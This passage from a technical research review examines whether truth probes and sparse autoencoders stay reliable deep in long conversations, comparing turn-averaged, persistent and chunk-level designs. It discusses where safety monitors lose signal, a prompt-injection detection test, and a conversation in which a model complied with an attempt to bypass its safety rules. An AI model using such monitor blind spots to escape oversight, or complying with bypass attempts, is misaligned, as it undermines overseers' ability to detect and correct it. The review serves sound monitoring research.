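Other results fit the first reading better. The exchange in which the model criticises its earlier answers lowered the margin for generic questions, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a truth direction without labels by looking for one that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Of 100 runs, they kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly in an empty prompt. After a conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on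 generic questions. If they were valid truth probes, a role-play about chakras should not make them fail on basic science.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give a way to measure how much of a probe's response to context is reasonable. They tested several kinds of truth probe on versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, using a hypothesis such as "The children are wet" after a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water". The *premise effect* is the resulting change in the probe's probability for the hypothesis:

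$$PE = p(h;\,q^{+}) - p(h)$$

They then replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, neither of which should affect the probability, and divided the resulting change by the change the relevant premise caused. If a relevant premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and random characters raise it to 0.59, the error is 0.09 / 0.3 = 0.3.

The probes generally responded to relevant premises, as the second reading predicts, but irrelevant text often changed their outputs too, which supports the first. Schouten and colleagues also shifted the model's activations for a premise along the probe's direction and checked whether the activations for the hypothesis moved the same way. Their results suggest that this direction is one of the things the model uses to draw the inference. The contexts were only a sentence or two long, so the results show that even a short context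 can affect a truth probe, but not what happens over many turns.

Refitting is less informative here than in the earlier cases. A probe refitted only on chakra questions after the chakras conversation could succeed by reversing the old direction, without finding a separate representation of the truth. A more useful test would be to train one probe on both generic and on-topic questions from many role-plays, always with real-world labels, and apply it to a role-play on a new topic. If it ranked both kinds of question correctly there, the model would still be encoding real-world truth, and the original probe would have been measuring something else.

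Researchers could also ask about consequences that never came up in the conversation. If a model treats the earth as flat, the probe's scores should change for "A ship can sail off the edge" as well as for sentences that resemble the script. Adding "Setting the role-play aside" to the question would test whether the change is limited to the role. On the second reading, the margin should become positive for questions with this phrase and stay negative for the same questions without it.

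### One vector with two meanings

In the cases so far, the activations changed along the probe's direction. In principle, the same activation could also mean different things in two conversations, because at any layer before the last attention layer, the model can still combine it with information from earlier tokens. For example, one vector could stand for "true" in an ordinary conversation and "true in this game" in a role-play, as long as later attention layers add the information that a game is going on.

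No tool that reads one activation at a time could detect the difference. If the toy activation (2, 4) occurs in both conversations, the toy probe gives it a probability of 0.73 both times, and the toy autoencoder activates the same feature with the same reconstruction error. Retraining on long conversations wouldn't help, because a function of the vector alone must give the same output for the same vector. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the usual interpretation of SAEs assumes that a feature keeps its meaning throughout a text, though they did not test any SAEs.

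Their steering experiment offers some indirect evidence that the same direction can have different effects. They found a direction at the token just before the answer that predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes", then added it to the model's activations. In an empty prompt, this pushed the model towards answering "Yes" to chakra questions, but after the chakras conversation it pushed the model towards "No". The effect on the consciousness questions was similar before and after the conversation, so a direction that passes a check in one long context may still have a different effect in another.

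The result doesn't prove that one activation had two meanings, because the team added the direction to different activations in the two contexts. A stricter test would be to copy an entire activation from one conversation into another and check whether its effect on the answer depends on the receiving conversation.

This kind of ambiguity has to end by the last attention layer, because after that the model can't bring in information from other tokens and the activation alone determines the next-token prediction. Reading a later layer might therefore help with ambiguous vectors, but it would not prevent the reversals in the chakras conversation, which persisted through the later layers.

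## Autoencoders trained on spans of text or with memory

A tool that reads one activation at a time can use the surrounding text only through what attention has already added to that activation. In 2026, three teams built SAEs that average over many tokens or carry features forward from earlier ones. Each team compared its design with ordinary per-token SAEs, and the differences help show what per-token training misses, although none of the teams set out to test whether ordinary SAEs stay valid far into a long context.

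### Reconstructing the average of a turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs on the average activation of a turn, which is one message from the user or the assistant. For a turn $T$ with $|T|$ tokens, the SAE reads the average and tries to rebuild it:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{x} - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(\bar{x})) \rVert^2$$

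The architecture is the same as for single tokens. The team used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a public collection of chat conversations. Their SAEs have 32,768 features and use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so that 128 features are active per input on average. The team trained them for three epochs on about 1.58 million averaged assistant turns. They also trained a per-token SAE on the 266 million tokens in the same turns, an average of about 168 tokens per turn.

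Averaging activations over a turn weakens features that are concentrated in a few tokens, while preserving those spread across the turn. Before the SAE applies its sparsity rule, a feature's score is a dot product plus an offset, so its score on the average activation equals the average of its scores on the tokens. A feature that scores 0.5 on every token still scores 0.5 on the average, but the other tokens dilute a high score on a single token, as they did for the mean-pooled probe for cyberattacks. A turn-averaged SAE would therefore be poor at detecting one harmful sentence in a long message.

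Der and colleagues measured each SAE's squared error as a fraction of the average squared length of its target. They also tested a *nested* SAE, in which half the features have to rebuild the turn's average while all of them together rebuild each token:

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

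The turn-averaged SAE has an error above 1 on single tokens, which is worse than returning zero every time. The nested SAE does almost as well as each specialised SAE on that SAE's own task, so the loss of single-token detail is avoidable.

The team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge lists of feature descriptions for 2,000 turns. It found the turn-averaged list a more complete description than a per-token list in 79.7% of direct comparisons. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with per-token ones. Its preference for turn-averaged features fell to 50.6% when the researchers supplied the beginning of its answer, although it still favoured them in other versions of the test.

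### Long documents and attribution graphs

Der and colleagues also applied their turn-averaged SAE to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, treating each document as a single turn about 150 times longer than the average turn in training. The SAE can take inputs of this length because an average has the same number of coordinates however many tokens go into it. For a financial document of 26,920 tokens, the turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for macroeconomics, which was missing from the per-token SAE's 128 strongest features. For a 30,023-token document that opens with a paper on drawing grass in real time, it had an active feature for computer graphics, which the per-token SAE missed.

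The SAE also found deep learning and AI research in the grass paper. Der and colleagues count these as aspects of the paper, but they look like false positives unless a later part of the document covers them. The test was qualitative, and the researchers picked these two documents from about 50. The test also shows little about activations deep in a context, because the average mixes all depths. The last 1,000 tokens make up only about 4% of the average for the financial document, so the SAE could describe the document sensibly even if those tokens' activations had changed completely.

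The paper's other long-context application is the *attribution graph*, which traces a model's output back to the features that contributed to it. Each node is an active feature at some layer, and each link estimates how much one feature affects another in a later layer. With 128 active features at each of four layers, a 60,000-token session would have about 31 million nodes. Grouping the tokens into turns of 168 would leave about 183,000. The weight of a link from feature $A$ in one turn to feature $B$ in another is

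$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t)$$

Here $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the strength of $A$ at token $t$, and $\hat{d}_A$ is its direction, scaled to length 1. The gradient $g_t$ measures how a small change in the activation at token $t$ affects $B$'s average score. $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the same for every token in the turn with a turn-averaged SAE and varies with a per-token SAE, but the formula produces one link per pair of turns in both cases. A per-token SAE can therefore give an equally compact graph, and Der and colleagues built such graphs as a baseline.

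The baseline did better on most of the team's measurements. They scored graphs for 300 conversations on *completeness*, the share of the nodes' input that comes from features rather than reconstruction error, and on *replacement*, the share of paths from input to output that run only through features. The nested SAE scored highest on both, followed by the per-token SAE and then the turn-averaged SAE. The team also pushed activations along a feature's direction and measured the effect on later features. The predicted effects almost always had the right sign for all three SAEs, but their sizes were least accurate for the turn-averaged SAE.

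In another test, a system prompt had 12 paragraphs with different instructions, and each of eight questions was relevant to one of them. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution rose for every question with all three SAEs, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points with turn averaging and 0.4 to 1.9 with the per-token SAE.

The best evidence for turn averaging comes from a single 14-turn conversation in which the model complied with an attempt to bypass its safety rules and then started repeating itself. The turn-averaged graph linked the repetition to a feature for such attempts. The per-token SAE had no such feature, and its graph linked the repetition to features labeled "chemical compound names" and "JSON" instead. But the researchers assembled this explanation by hand from a much larger graph.

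The 300 conversations had two, four or six turns. At 168 tokens per turn, six turns come to about 1,000 tokens, which is no longer than the excerpts used to train many ordinary SAEs. None of these comparisons by Der and colleagues included a per-token SAE trained on long conversations or documents.

### A memory for each feature

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a separate reconstruction for each token but gave every feature a memory. At token $t$, the encoder first computes each feature's strength $a_j^{(t)}$ in the usual way, with about 20 features active. Each feature then updates a running state:

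$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the states $h_j$ instead of the strengths $a_j$. The coefficient $\lambda_j$, learned separately for each feature, determines how much of the old state is kept at each step. It grows during training, up to a limit of 0.999, if carrying the feature forward reduces the reconstruction error. All states are zero at the start of each 256-token training sequence.

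Suppose a feature is active once, with strength 10, and never again. Its state then develops as follows:

| $\lambda_j$ | At that token | 1 token later | 10 tokens later | 100 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0090 |

A higher coefficient makes the trace last longer but also weaker, so a slow feature builds up a strong state only if it is active repeatedly. Even at the limit of 0.999, half of the state is gone after about 700 tokens, and practically nothing is left after 60,000. Most learned coefficients are far lower, with a median of about 0.13 for Pythia-160M and 0.34 for Pythia-12B. At 0.34, only about 1% of the state remains after four tokens.

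Luo and colleagues based the design on two measurements of ordinary SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. First, they measured how strongly activations still point in a feature's direction after the feature has been active. In real documents, this signal faded roughly in proportion to $\tau^{-0.32}$, where $\tau$ is the number of tokens since the feature was active. In text made of sentences from different documents, the exponent was about −0.9. After 512 tokens, the signal therefore falls to about 14% of its size at one token in real documents, but to less than 1% in the shuffled text. Some of what a feature represents lasts as long as the document stays on the same subject.

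The second measurement tested whether features from earlier tokens help reconstruct the current activation. Luo and colleagues left the SAE unchanged and added a correction to its output $\hat{x}^{(t)}$:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{corrected}}^{(t)} = \hat{x}^{(t)} + W_{\text{dec}}\left(w_\tau \odot f^{(t-\tau)}\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature's strength $\tau$ tokens earlier is multiplied by its own weight in $w_\tau$. The weights were fitted on 200 documents, and the error was measured on 100 others. Features from the previous token removed 0.89% of the error for one Pythia SAE and 0.61% for another. Features from 32 tokens earlier removed 0.22% and 0.13%. For Gemma, the gain was about 0.40% at one token and 0.02% at 16 tokens. Features from unrelated text gave no gain, so the effect is real but tiny. It would lower the FVU of the standard Gemma SAE from about 0.271 to 0.270.

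Presumably, attention has already copied most of what matters from earlier tokens into the current activation, where an ordinary SAE can read it. The full Persistent SAE doesn't reconstruct better than the standard SAE either. It explains 73% of the variance in Gemma, the same as the standard SAE, and 93% in Pythia, compared with 94%. When its decoder can use only the 20 largest states, it explains 69% in Gemma, compared with 72% for the standard SAE under the same restriction.

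Memory helps more with reading the general subject of a text. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained linear probes to predict the current subject from SAE features. They also tried a simple alternative, a running average of an ordinary SAE's features with the same coefficient for all of them. These are the AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B:

| Features the probe reads | With 1% of features | With all features |
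|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary SAE with running average, $\lambda$ = 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest features first | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Persistent SAEs are much better at concentrating information about a text's subject in a few features. But a probe that uses every feature performs best on a running average of an ordinary SAE's features, which requires no new SAE. An ordinary SAE's features therefore already contain much of this information, and part of the difficulty is combining it across tokens. The averaged features reconstruct activations poorly, but a monitor can use them for classification and the original features for everything else.

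Luo and colleagues also tested Persistent SAEs on prompt injection, where text that an AI agent reads contains hidden instructions. They used Gemma 2 2B as an outside monitor that read records of another model's work. They trained probes at the last token of the suspicious passage and applied them unchanged up to 350 tokens later. With ordinary SAE features, accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal. The test measures how well a signal lasts after an event, and an ordinary feature for hidden instructions may be working correctly if it stops activating once the instructions end. Luo and colleagues suggest that the slow features may also last because later text reactivates them.

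Luo and colleagues measured persistence on documents of at most 1,024 tokens. When they increased the length of the training text for Pythia from 32 to 512 tokens, the median coefficient rose only from 0.122 to 0.151, but the 95th percentile rose from 0.394 to 0.502. Training on much longer text might therefore make the slowest features even slower. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison were trained on the same total of about 500 million tokens, but Luo and colleagues did not test one trained on long documents.

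### Rebuilding a chunk or predicting its neighbour

Averages still contain a good deal of surface detail, such as a passage's typical words and formatting. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tried to remove more of it by changing what the SAE has to predict. They took pairs of neighbouring chunks, $A$ and $B$, from the same document and computed their average activations, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. Their *Mean-Chunk* SAE rebuilds the average it reads. Their *Cross-Chunk* SAE reads one average and predicts the other:

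$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2\right)$$

Two passages about a volcanic eruption may share hardly any words. A feature for one passage's vocabulary would help Mean-Chunk but not Cross-Chunk, while a feature for volcanoes would help both. (A third version combines the two objectives, and all three also have a term that revives unused features.)

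The SAEs have 65,536 features and read one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Wang and colleagues trained them on a billion tokens, divided into about five million chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They trained two per-token SAEs on the same text, a standard one and a *temporal* one that encourages neighbouring tokens to share features.

A language model judged 1,000 randomly sampled features from each SAE and classified 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's as representing a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% of the standard SAE's. The difference was larger for passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another. After the researchers removed words that signal such a change, such as "wait", a Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of these passages, while the per-token SAEs' features detected fewer than 5%. The temporal SAE did best on the original wording of the reasoning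 passages.

Cross-Chunk, which predicts the neighbouring chunk, was better at matching passages by subject. The task was to find another chunk from the same document among 749 candidates, with little overlap in wording. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE. Mean-Chunk was better at steering the model's output towards a feature's concept.

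Cross-Chunk loses more than single-token detail. A separate network without a sparsity limit, trained on the same prediction task, explained only 68% of the variance in a neighbouring chunk's average, and wider versions did hardly any better. Roughly a third of the variance therefore seems specific to the passage, and training Cross-Chunk doesn't reward keeping it. A security vulnerability in one function would probably be part of that third, because the next function is usually safe.

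These results can't establish that chunk-level SAEs work deep in a context, because Wang and colleagues ran every chunk through the model separately, with position numbers restarting from zero and no access to earlier text. Even when a chunk came from the end of a long document, its activations came from at most 511 tokens into a context. The per-token baselines had the same limit. The advantages of chunk-level training therefore appear in short text too, and they reflect the kinds of features that the per-token reconstruction objective favors at any depth.

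A monitor could avoid long contexts by cutting a 60,000-token session into about 120 chunks, running the model on each one separately, and applying an SAE or probe to activations much like those it was trained on. In the flat-earth role-play, this might make a factuality probe work again, because most chunks would no longer include the agreement to play a role. But the activations would come from a second run of the model on isolated passages, so the monitor could miss anything that depends on earlier text, including why the model wrote what it did.

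### Fine-tuning on longer sequences

The simplest remedy is to train an existing SAE a little further on activations from long documents, without changing its design. He et al. proposed this in 2024 to address the modest rise in Llama Scope's error on longer text, and Chughtai and Lau suggested it for the much larger failure in GPT-2. There appears to be no published test of this.

Short fine-tuning can repair other errors in SAEs. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) changed the objective for only the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run, so that the SAE had to match the model's next-token predictions as well as its activations. This cut delta loss by 20% to 50%. Several ways of fine-tuning gave similar gains that were not additive, which suggests that they all corrected the same error. That error affects SAEs on ordinary text,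 so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning would help deep in a long context. A test of fine-tuning on long documents therefore needs a control SAE that gets the same amount of extra training on short excerpts, to distinguish a repair for long contexts from a general improvement.

An experiment by Der and colleagues is a closer parallel, although it concerns a different kind of unfamiliar text. SAEs trained only on the assistant's turns had errors of 0.27 to 0.36 on the user's turns, depending on the layer. A second set, trained on both kinds of turn, had errors of 0.10 to 0.17 on user turns and reconstructed assistant turns at least as well as the first set did. An SAE can therefore learn a new kind of text without getting worse on the old kind. However, the team trained the second set from scratch, on about twice as many turns.

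Fine-tuning a sparse autoencoder on long documents would be feasible. At two bytes per number, 25 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B take up about 205 gigabytes. Getting enough variety is harder, because 25 million tokens make up only about 420 documents of 60,000 tokens each. Taking 2,500 activations from each of 10,000 such documents would give a more varied sample of the same size, but the model would have to process 600 million tokens.

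*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes several SAEs for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which is four times Llama Scope's training length but only 3% of the model's window. Training used 500 million tokens in total. These SAEs would allow a first test that takes little compute, because positions 1,025 to 4,096 are inside their training range but outside Llama Scope's. If short training sequences cause Llama Scope's extra error, its error should rise more than theirs over those positions, relative to each SAE's own level before position 1,024.

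Even if fine-tuning lowered the error, the features' labels might no longer be accurate. Fine-tuning can shift a feature's direction, so a feature labeled as insecure code might start responding to something else that is common in long sessions. Researchers would have to recheck the labels with examples from short documents and from deep in long ones.
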